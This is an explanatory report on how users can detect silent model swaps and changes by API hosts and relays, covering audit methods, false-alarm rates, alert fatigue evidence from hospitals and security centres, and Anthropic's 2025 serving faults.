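The studies agree that silent changes are too common to ignore. For an open model on a commercial host, it is reasonable to plan for one noticeable change per endpoint per year, though two or three would not be surprising. OpenAI's API looks much steadier, at least for the models monitored in 2025. Relays are probably less stable than hosts, since three of 35 combinations showed large shifts within about two weeks, but the data don't support a yearly rate.

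For the user who changes relay four times a year, the configuration trigger would fire at the start of 54% of swaps if the silent rate were 0.86, and 29% if it were 2.4. Both rates come from hosts, so the true share for a relay user could well be lower. A configuration trigger alone is a weak defence for anyone who keeps the same relay for months, but it is more reasonable for a customer of OpenAI's own API.

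### What data would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is a long series of tests on relays, with the same keys and price groups throughout. Researchers would need to choose the relays at random from a broad list. They would also need to test the official API at the same times, to measure how often the method reports a change when there is none.

Such a study could distinguish one change a year from three by monitoring fifty relays for six months, which would provide 25 endpoint-years. If the true rate were one change a year, the researchers would expect 25 changes, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 1.5 a year.

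Choosing a test is harder. Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year at the prices Chauvin and colleagues paid, or $13 for the whole study. But many relay customers buy reasoning models, which cost more to probe, and a relay that adds thousands of hidden tokens makes every short request expensive. Two endpoints in the border-input search exposed none of their reasoning, so the first token wasn't available to B3IT. Log-probability tracking has similar problems. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. Weekly KBF audits would avoid most of these difficulties but would miss compressed models and short swaps. At 67 cents each, 1,300 audits would cost about $870, plus the cost of fresh official answers.

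Researchers also need a provider's complete log of changes, with their true dates, to count how many detections were real and how many changes the tests missed. Together AI publishes its redirects, but these don't include new drivers or replacement servers. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether companies' public notices let outsiders tell when a deployed model has changed. It warns that a published evaluation may describe a different version from the one customers receive. Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure, and is still monitoring a number of APIs, with a public website planned. Logs from hosts would only partly help relay users, who would also need to know which host the relay was using that day.

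## Which swaps each trigger misses

A user can miss a swap in two ways. Either the trigger never fires, so no audit runs, or an audit runs and finds nothing. The chance of catching a swap is therefore

P(an audit runs during the swap) × P(that audit detects it).

If a trigger starts an audit during 90% of swaps and the audit has a power of 0.3, the user catches 27% of the swaps. A perfect trigger would raise this only to 30%, whereas an audit with a power of 0.9 would raise it to 81% with the original trigger.

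The table shows how well each trigger detects five kinds of swap that are hard to catch. A configuration trigger fires only if the swap begins with a new address or key, so its column assumes that change. Without it, the trigger misses all five.

| Swap | Schedule | Configuration change | Two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A weekly audit usually runs before or after it | The audit runs in time | Can fire within a day if the effect is large |
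| Gradual | Misses it if each audit compares only with the previous one | The audit runs too early, when little has changed | May never fire if the thresholds follow recent traffic |
| Partial | The audit runs but may find nothing | The audit runs but may find nothing | Seldom fires, because daily figures barely move |
| Closely related substitute | The audit runs but may find nothing | The audit runs but may find nothing | Seldom fires if both models have similar speed, length and refusals |
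| Limited to some accounts or prompts | The audit finds nothing if it uses other accounts or prompts | The audit finds nothing if it uses other accounts or prompts | Can fire, but the audit that follows may find nothing |

The two-signal rule is much less likely to detect partial substitution. In the earlier example, a swap raised the refusal rate from 2% to 5%, and the refusal signal fired on 56% of days. If the substitute answers only a tenth of the requests, the refusal rate rises to 2.3% and the signal fires on 8% of days, compared with 5% when there is no swap. If all five signals weaken to the same extent, the rule fires about once every 18 days.

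Signals are more useful when a relay swaps the model for only some accounts or types of request, because they come from the user's own work. If two signals fire but the audit passes, the relay may be rerouting the odd-looking requests but not the standard probes, so the user should send copies of those requests to a trusted source.

### Detecting a substitute that answers one request in ten

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit designed specifically for partial substitution. It works only for models with publicly downloadable weights, because the auditor must run a copy of the claimed model and calculate how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is under that copy.

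The calculation uses surprisal, which is −ln of the probability that the copy gives to a token. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of 6.9. Each answer gets the score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal expected at that point in the text, and σₜ² is its variance. Answers from the claimed model mostly score near zero. Another model is more likely to choose tokens that the copy considers improbable, which pushes the score up.

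Honest hosts also affect the scores by choosing their own temperature, repetition penalties and standing instructions. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a partial substitute makes a few answers stand out. The audit therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choosing a count that each would exceed in at most 5% of audits.

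The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest commercial endpoints. The table shows the power to detect several substitutes. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | 5% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 200 requests | 25% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 400 requests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
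| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Small shares are hard to detect because the audit needs a minimum number of high-scoring answers to raise an alarm. For short Qwen answers, at least eight of the 200 had to score above 3. A substitute with a 10% share supplies about 20 answers, so nearly half of them have to score that high. With a 5% share, it supplies only about ten, so most of them have to.

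Larger audits usually help. For short Qwen answers, a single audit of 400 requests caught a 10% share 62% of the time, while two separate audits of 200 requests would catch it 55% of the time if their results were independent. But when Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the audit never caught a 10% share at 200 or 400 requests, so even running it daily for a year could miss that swap.

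An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and requires two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. It can't test GPT or Claude, because their developers don't publish the weights.

### Why GPT-6 Luna is harder to catch than Claude Haiku 4.5

The best figures for closed models come from the relay study. Wu and colleagues mixed stored answers from an official model with answers from a cheaper one, simulated 1,000 relays for each combination, and counted how many their accuracy test flagged.

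| Official model | Substitute | 10% share | 25% share | 50% share | 100% share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

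The test relies on a gap in accuracy, and that gap is proportional to the share of questions the substitute answers. When Luna answered every question, it usually scored no more than 20 points below Astra. If Luna answered only a quarter of them, the score would usually drop by about five points at most, which is hardly more than the official Astra's score varies between collections. Some questions concern recent events, and Luna may know about newer ones than Astra does, which would narrow the gap further.

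Real relays are probably harder to catch than these simulated ones. The researchers chose questions that the cheaper models got wrong, then used those same wrong answers in the simulations. They had at most three answers per question from each substitute. They also ran only one test on each simulated relay, while the field study had to correct for running many tests.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, explain more generally why close relatives are so difficult. Their audit, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings and looks for "tells", which are answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give. If the substitute has a share ε of the requests and gives a tell with probability q, an audit of m requests sees none with probability (1 − εq)ᵐ. To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor needs about

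m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With a 10% share, a tell in half of the substitute's answers and a 5% chance of a miss, that is 60 requests. With a 5% share, it is 120.

A substitute closely related to the claimed model may produce no distinctive answers and only choose some answers slightly more often. The number of requests needed to detect it then grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of traffic the substitute handles, so halving that share quadruples the requests needed. With 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average across 218 of 272 pairs of models. The models in the other 54 pairs were too similar for the audit, and many of these pairs came from the same family.

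Model equality testing can miss a swap to a compressed copy of the same model when the copy supplies only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from compressed copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

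Audits that tolerate hidden instructions can miss swaps affecting half or more of an endpoint's requests. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three different calendars, and records which one it chooses. Added instructions caused a false alarm in only 1 of 15 tests, compared with 10 of 15 for model equality testing. But the audit passed an endpoint where GPT-4o-mini answered half of the requests for GPT-4o, and another where GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of those for GPT-5.4. The researchers argue that a provider benefits less from cheating if it has to serve the real model so often, but a relay that replaces half its answers would still save a good part of its costs.

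### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's three overlapping serving faults are a useful test of the triggers because the company has published what went wrong and when.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

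The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third arose when new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspects it also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

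The company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated wrong token. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed across hardware platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

An outside customer who audited Sonnet 4 every Monday with 200 requests would have run four audits before Anthropic began releasing its routing fix on 4 September. The audits on 11, 18 and 25 August would each have contained fewer than two misrouted answers on average, with a one-in-five chance of containing none. The 1 September audit would have had a better chance of detecting the misrouting, because at the peak rate of 16% it would have contained 32 misrouted answers. But those answers still came from Sonnet 4 and might not have looked unusual. By then, complaints had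 already risen sharply and Anthropic was investigating.

A configuration trigger would not have fired, because customers' addresses and keys stayed the same. A customer who joined in mid-August would have audited the model on the first day, and it would almost certainly have passed.

The two-signal rule would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks too, because the fault affected only 0.8% of requests, too few to move the daily averages. The rule could have worked better on the second fault if the user had treated Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer as enough reason for an audit. Suppose they appeared in one answer in 1,000. An audit of 200 requests would have an 18% chance of containing one, but a program that sends 5,000 requests a day would receive about five such answers daily. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

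Customers could also have compared Anthropic's API with the same models on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which the faults barely affected. The second and third faults did not reach either platform, and the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

### Why a pass on the first day is weak evidence

The calculations so far assume that a relay treats probes like any other request. But an operator may recognise the probes, or swap fewer of a new customer's requests at first. Miao and colleagues point out that the share of swapped requests can then differ between the audit and the user's ordinary traffic. If the relay swaps none of the probes, a larger audit won't detect the swaps.

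This is a particular problem for configuration triggers. An audit just after a key change is the easiest for an operator to anticipate, because it consists of the first requests on the new key.

In the earlier example of 1,000 newly adopted endpoints, the audit caught 203 of the 250 that served the wrong model, so about 6% of the endpoints that passed served the wrong model. If half of the 250 operators served the real model on the first day, the audit would flag only about 108 of the 250, and 17% of the endpoints that passed would later serve the wrong model.

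Nobody has measured how many operators do this. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the relay that fell almost 25 points behind at the retest would fit this pattern. But two others improved by about as much, so ordinary changes of supplier could explain all three.

### Probes that resemble ordinary requests

One response is to make the probes look like ordinary requests. Asking for a random digit 50 times costs little but is easy to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, each sent to the endpoint only once.

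The auditor also collects 100 answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model. The test scores each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens its tokens appear, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the copy's 100. If both are the same model, the ranks should spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 prompts in each tenth of the range. A substitute tends to make the ranks cluster.

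The researchers averaged the test's power over all possible shares of substituted requests, from none to all. The average was 0.39 for a copy of Gemma-2-9B compressed to 4 bits, compared with 0.21 for model equality testing. For the 8-bit copy it was only 0.05, about the false-alarm rate.

Like *API-TAIL*, the test needs a model with published weights. It also reacts to harmless changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it gave false alarms in 8 of 15 tests with added instructions. When Mei and colleagues raised its threshold to allow for legitimate settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions in their main tests with short answers. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against an operator who knows how it works.

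For closed models, users can write new probes and keep them private. *KBF* makes this fairly easy because it can generate fresh factual questions for each audit, though the paper offers no guarantee against an operator who recognises every probe. Wang and colleagues tested the value of unseen probes by training a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed on the 48 probes used in training and failed on 12 new ones.

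Users of open models may not need probes. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt, so in principle a user could apply it to answers the endpoint has already given in normal work. The user would first have to set the threshold for that kind of work.

### Unpredictable timing and later repeats

Random timing works best together with fresh questions and the same account, key and price group as the real work.

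A single audit after a key change can miss a relay that behaves well only at first, so the user should repeat it. A sensible plan is to run one audit before the real work starts and another at a random time in each of the next several weeks.

Repeating an audit adds little when the substitute is a close relative of the advertised model and has already passed once. Pooling the answers from several audits can help, as larger audits did in most cases in *API-TAIL*. But pooling assumes that the swap was in place throughout. If it began after the second of four audits, half of the pooled answers come from the genuine model, so a full substitution looks like a partial one.

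### Proof from the provider's hardware

Hardware attestation avoids the problem with probes by using the provider's chips to prove what software is running. Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that even its owner can't read or alter.

When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and signs a report containing it. The software then checks the hash of the model's weights and creates an encryption key inside the protected area, so that the user's encrypted connection ends there. The user verifies the signature and compares the reported hash with one computed from the published code.

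The protection slows the model modestly. The researchers ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it fell by 15%.

The main obstacle to attestation is adoption, because users can't add it themselves. The provider has to install suitable hardware and publish its serving code, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also proves less for a closed model. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model's weights, but for a closed model, an outsider can confirm only that the same name always refers to the same weights, so attestation is excellent for detecting changes but can't fully establish which model is running.

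Attestation would also have done little about Anthropic's faults. It could have shown that the software changed on 25 August, but not that the new version contained a bug.

A relay that only forwards requests has no model of its own to attest. The model's developer could instead sign each answer to let the relay's customers check where it came from. Wu and colleagues note that such a signature protects only the fields it covers, so a signature on the answer alone would not verify the token count on the bill. The ordinary relay APIs they tested offered no such proof.

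## False alarms and alert fatigue

Somebody has to investigate an audit's alarms, and if most of them are false, that person may stop investigating. The share of alarms that are false depends on the audit's error rate and on how rare real changes are.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an endpoint changes 0.86 times a year, the rate in the log-probability study, and a user tests it every day with a 5% false-alarm rate. The 365 tests produce about 18 false alarms a year. Even if the test catches every real change, the share of alarms that are real is only

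0.86 / (0.86 + 18.25) = 4.5%,

or fewer than one in 20. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same schedule gives about one false alarm every three years, and 70% of the alarms are real.

The table shows the number of false alarms per endpoint per year and, in brackets, the largest possible share of alarms that are real.

| Schedule | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hourly | 438 (0.2%) | 88 (1%) | 8.8 (9%) |
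| Daily | 18 (4.5%) | 3.7 (19%) | 0.4 (70%) |
| Weekly | 2.6 (25%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.05 (94%) |

The share of alarms that are real rises only a little if the model changes more often. At 2.4 changes a year, the higher rate from the B3IT study, 12% of the alarms from the daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would be real.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Attacks are so rare that the false-alarm rate limits the software's usefulness more than its ability to detect attacks does. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still lists this problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after many have proved unimportant.

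Testing more endpoints leaves the share of alarms that are real unchanged, but there are more alarms to investigate. A company that tests 100 endpoints daily at a 5% false-positive rate gets 1,825 false alarms a year (five a day) and at most 86 real ones. At a 0.1% rate, it gets about 37 false alarms a year.

For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the number of detected changes divided by the number of tests. This limit is 1.7% for a weekly test, 0.24% for a daily one and about 0.01% for an hourly one. That is why the log-probability study needed such a strict threshold.

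### Why repeating a test produces more false alarms

If a user runs one independent test a day on an unchanged endpoint, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 51% after two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

Adding each day's answers to a growing sample doesn't solve the problem. Someone who tests the whole sample at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and someone who keeps testing forever is certain to get one. The p-value drifts up and down by chance, and each test is another opportunity for it to fall below the threshold.

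An e-value avoids this by measuring the evidence as winnings in a fair game. Suppose an endpoint answers a certain prompt with "blue" half the time. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each new answer, stakes 40% of it on "blue" at even odds. A "blue" answer multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. These multipliers average 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain while the endpoint stays the same.

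Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they look and whenever they stop. Out of 100 unchanged endpoints, at most five on average would ever raise a false alarm, compared with five a day in the earlier example.

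If the endpoint changes and starts answering "blue" 70% of the time, the money typically grows by about 8.6% per answer and reaches 20 units after about 37 answers.

In this simple version, the auditor loses money while the endpoint stays the same, which delays detection later. After 100 answers from the unchanged endpoint, the typical balance is below 0.001 units, and detecting the same change then takes about 142 answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this by combining games that start at different times, since a weighted sum of such games is also fair. If a game with 1% of the original stake starts just before the change, the auditor needs about 92 answers to detect it.

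As *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, raising the threshold on a monitor of this kind reduces false alarms but increases detection delay.

The guarantee also holds only if the auditor has correctly described how an unchanged endpoint behaves. If "blue" is more common at night, or if the auditor estimated the 50% from a small sample, the game is no longer fair and the money can grow even if the model hasn't changed. Stability Monitor uses e-values, yet it recorded a change at nearly every fingerprint of one unstable Kimi K2 host.

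### Rolling tests and e-values in "Who Drifted"

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares an e-value method with two older ones on a problem close to a model audit. Many companies use a strong language model to grade their product's answers. This judge is usually behind an API too, so grades can fall because the product got worse or because the judge changed.

To tell these apart, Li set aside 200 items that people had already graded. After every five items of ordinary work, the judge graded one of the 200, and the monitor compared its grade with the human one. Because these items stay the same, changes in the product or its users can't affect the result. Fixed probes have the same advantage over signals from ordinary traffic.

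Li simulated streams of 1,200 items, with 60 runs for each condition, and changed the judge after item 300. In one condition, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced its Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised most grades by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the model stayed the same but was told to grade more strictly, and most grades fell. The experiment used two datasets, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries.

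The first of the older methods, a rolling z-test, compares the latest grades with the baseline after every new observation and raises an alarm when the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Li calls this the industry's default. The second, Page–Hinkley, adds up small deviations over time. Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed.

| Data | Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay, new version | Median delay, stricter prompt |
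|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers | E-value | 3% | 97% | 97% | 498 items | 370 items |
| Answers | Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 130 | 138 |
| Answers | Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 555 | 530 |
| Summaries | E-value | 3% | 83% | 100% | 555 | 205 |
| Summaries | Rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% | 168 | 72 |
| Summaries | Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% | 550 | 248 |

The z-test raised an alarm in practically every run, so its alarms are weak evidence that the model has changed, even though its detection rates look respectable. On the answers, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the judge had changed, which accounts for the 27% missing from the detection rate.

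The e-value method's reliability came with a delay about three to four times as long as the z-test's. One item in five was a probe, so its 498 items included about 100 probes, compared with 26 for the z-test. At one probe an hour, the e-value method would take about four days, compared with about one for the z-test.

The method also needs enough probes. With 50 fixed items and one probe for every 20 items of work, it detected the new version in only 7% of runs.

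Page–Hinkley is the fairer comparison because it also kept false alarms low. The e-value method did much better than Page–Hinkley on the new version and about as well or better on the stricter prompt. But Li computed the baseline exactly, from stored grades of every fixed item. A relay user has to estimate it from a sample of an endpoint that may vary from day to day, so the 3% may not hold for them.

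### How people respond to frequent alerts

The best evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals and from security operations centres, where analysts review signs of possible attacks.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Among the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward required no action. When nurses were outside the room, their modelled response time to a potentially critical alarm rose with the number of needless alarms the patient had had in the previous two hours. In intensive care, it rose from 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 needless alarms to 8.5 minutes after at least 80. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

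Most of the difference on the ward came from the slowest responses. The median response time was no higher in the noisiest group, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rose from 18 minutes to 58. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so some nurses may have been slow because they were busy, not because they distrusted the alarm.

A larger study found a much smaller effect for serious alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and 128 more alarms an hour added one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five more alarms an hour added a second. Staff in a noisy department apparently still respond quickly to the alarms marked as most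 serious.

Repetition seems to matter as well. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million on-screen reminders, for example about vaccines. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with clinicians being 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats for the same patient with a further 10% drop. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months, so the study does not support the idea that people simply get used to an alert.

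Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. In the study *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When the hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing didn't change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had little effect.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) varied the share of false alarms. The 51 participants, recruited at a university, each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious log-ins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

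The second group took about 40% more time than the first. Its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the first group. Participants in both groups caught a median of about 85% of the real alarms.

The fall in precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because the second group had fewer real alarms to find. If that group had escalated about a fifth of its 43 false alarms, as the first group did, and caught six of its seven real ones, its precision would have been about 0.40. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. The clearest effect on behaviour was therefore the extra time, and a session of under an hour can't show what happens after months of false alarms.

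Over time, people often deal with a noisy rule by making it narrower. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traces nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Each exception may have made sense at first, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it was still needed.

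### What carries over to model audits

A nurse may hear 80 needless alarms in two hours, while a user who tests one endpoint daily gets 18 false alarms in a year. That user is unlikely to be overloaded, so the response times from hospitals don't apply directly.

Distrust is the more relevant danger. Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on about that share of its alarms. If users responded the same way to the daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would act on only 4.5% of its alarms. With a power of 0.8, the first alarm would then lead to action in about 4% of swaps. With the same power and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would lead to action in a little over half of swaps.

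Each audit alarm also takes longer to deal with than a clinical alert. The paper *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each. To investigate a suspected model swap, the user has to check the settings, repeat the audit and perhaps write to the provider, who may not reply. A few false alarms a month could therefore be enough to make a small team give up.

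This last point is a guess, because none of these studies involved people who audit language models. An experiment could give teams the same audit results with different numbers of false alarms and record how many real swaps they investigated after several months.

Even without such an experiment, the hospital findings suggest two easy precautions: reserving the most urgent alerts for the strongest evidence, and sending one alert per suspected change instead of one after every failed audit.

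### Alarms for software and alarms for people

A trigger can start an automatic audit without alerting anyone. More false alarms are acceptable in that case, because they don't cause alert fatigue.

Suppose that finding a swap early saves a company $500. An automatic KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs 67 cents. If the audit would find the swap, it is worth running whenever the chance of a swap exceeds 0.67/500, or about 0.13%. A half-hour investigation by a person paid $50 an hour costs $25, so it is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 5%. Evidence far too weak to justify calling someone can therefore still justify an automatic audit.

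In the five-signal example, the rule that fires on any one signal fired falsely on about 83 days a year. Calling a person each time would be intolerable, but 83 automatic audits cost about $56. KBF's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.6%, in which case five or six of those audits would wrongly report a mismatch. If the software repeats each failed audit with fresh questions and calls someone only when both fail, it would make a false call about once every three years at that rate.

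The same method makes a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate usable. A second test after each alarm cuts the false alarms from 18 a year to 0.9, and a third cuts them to 0.05. This takes only about 20 extra tests a year.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a hidden instruction or different hardware caused the first audit to fail, the repeat will fail for the same reason. Requiring confirmation also misses some real swaps. Two independent audits, each with a power of 0.8, both detect a swap only 64% of the time, though a sensitive trigger will usually provide another chance to detect it within days.

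Software can also adjust the amount of testing to the evidence. In the part of Li's monitor that watches the product, the probability of sending an item to the expensive judge is

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) · W/threshold, up to a maximum of 1,

where π₀ is the lowest sampling rate and W is the current e-value. If π₀ is 2% and W is halfway to the threshold, the monitor samples 51% of items. This cost between 21% and 28% as much as having the expensive judge grade everything. The cheapest setting missed most declines in quality, however, and on the faintest ones the method did no better than a fixed budget of the same size.

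Security teams divide the work in a similar way, using a method called risk-based alerting. Software combines minor alerts about the same computer or user, and an analyst sees them only if the total risk is high enough. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the method on eight collections of alerts. Their combined score averaged an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking alerts by severity and 0.87 for the best single component. This supports combining weak signals before calling a person. But the researchers knew which alerts came from attacks, whereas relay users rarely know when a swap has happened.

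It is reasonable to automate the audit but leave the decision about the provider to a person. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, report that most security centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. They also describe the danger of relying on people alone. Before the 2013 data theft at the American retailer Target, detection software found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore alerted the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. An extra audit carries much less risk than deleting a file or changing provider, because at worst it wastes a little money.

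### True alarms that do not matter

An alarm can be correct but useless. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. One analyst said 99% of the alarms were false positives, but the interviews showed that most of these were "benign triggers", in which the rule had worked correctly and the activity was legitimate. One customer's shop sold a fold-down "drop table", and every sale set off a database attack alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

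In model audits, a hardware change can trigger an alarm that some users don't need to act on. When Parasail replaced a failed machine, Stability Monitor correctly detected a difference, but a user who cared only about getting the right model had nothing to do. Whether such an alarm is false depends on how "change" is defined. It is false under Chauvin and colleagues' definition, which covers only changes to the model's parameters, but not for Leshin and colleagues, who were looking for any change in behaviour.

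The base-rate calculation therefore overstates how many of the audit's alarms are useful. The 0.86 changes a year probably include new hardware and software. If only half of them matter to the user, the share of useful alarms from the daily test at 0.1% falls from 70% to 35%, and a better statistical test won't raise it much. The user has to check whether a change affects their own work, for example by running a small set of typical tasks before and after it.

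Announced updates are easier to deal with. The user can record the date, expect the change audit to fail, and collect a new baseline once the new version has passed an identity audit. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a security team that investigated a flood of unusual network traffic, which came from a new tool another department had installed without telling them.

A user who switches off alarms around an announced update, or for a host that often changes its hardware, should give each exception an end date, since the Sigma maintainers rarely removed theirs. The exception should also not depend on anything the relay controls. Dhananjeyan and U found that an attacker could satisfy 64% of the exceptions based on file locations by choosing a suitable file name. A relay could just as easily evade an audit that ignores differences whenever the returned model name contains a new date, because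 the relay writes that name.

### Disclosed routing

Some developers disclose that a different model may answer certain requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This can look like a partial substitution in an audit, even though the announcement disclosed it to customers.

If the safeguards redirect some of the probes to the weaker model, the answers will partly match that model even on Anthropic's own API. A reference that contains only answers from Fable 5 itself would then make an honest relay look as if it had substituted the weaker model. This is another reason to collect the reference on the day of the audit, because if the official API redirects the same probes, the two sets of answers should still match.

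A dishonest relay could also use the announcement to blame Anthropic's safeguards for every weak answer. If the weaker model's answers are recognisable, the user can check this by sending the same requests to the relay and the official API and comparing how often a weaker model answers. For example, if the official API redirects four of 200 requests but a weaker model answers 20 of them through the relay, the official safeguards don't explain the other 16.

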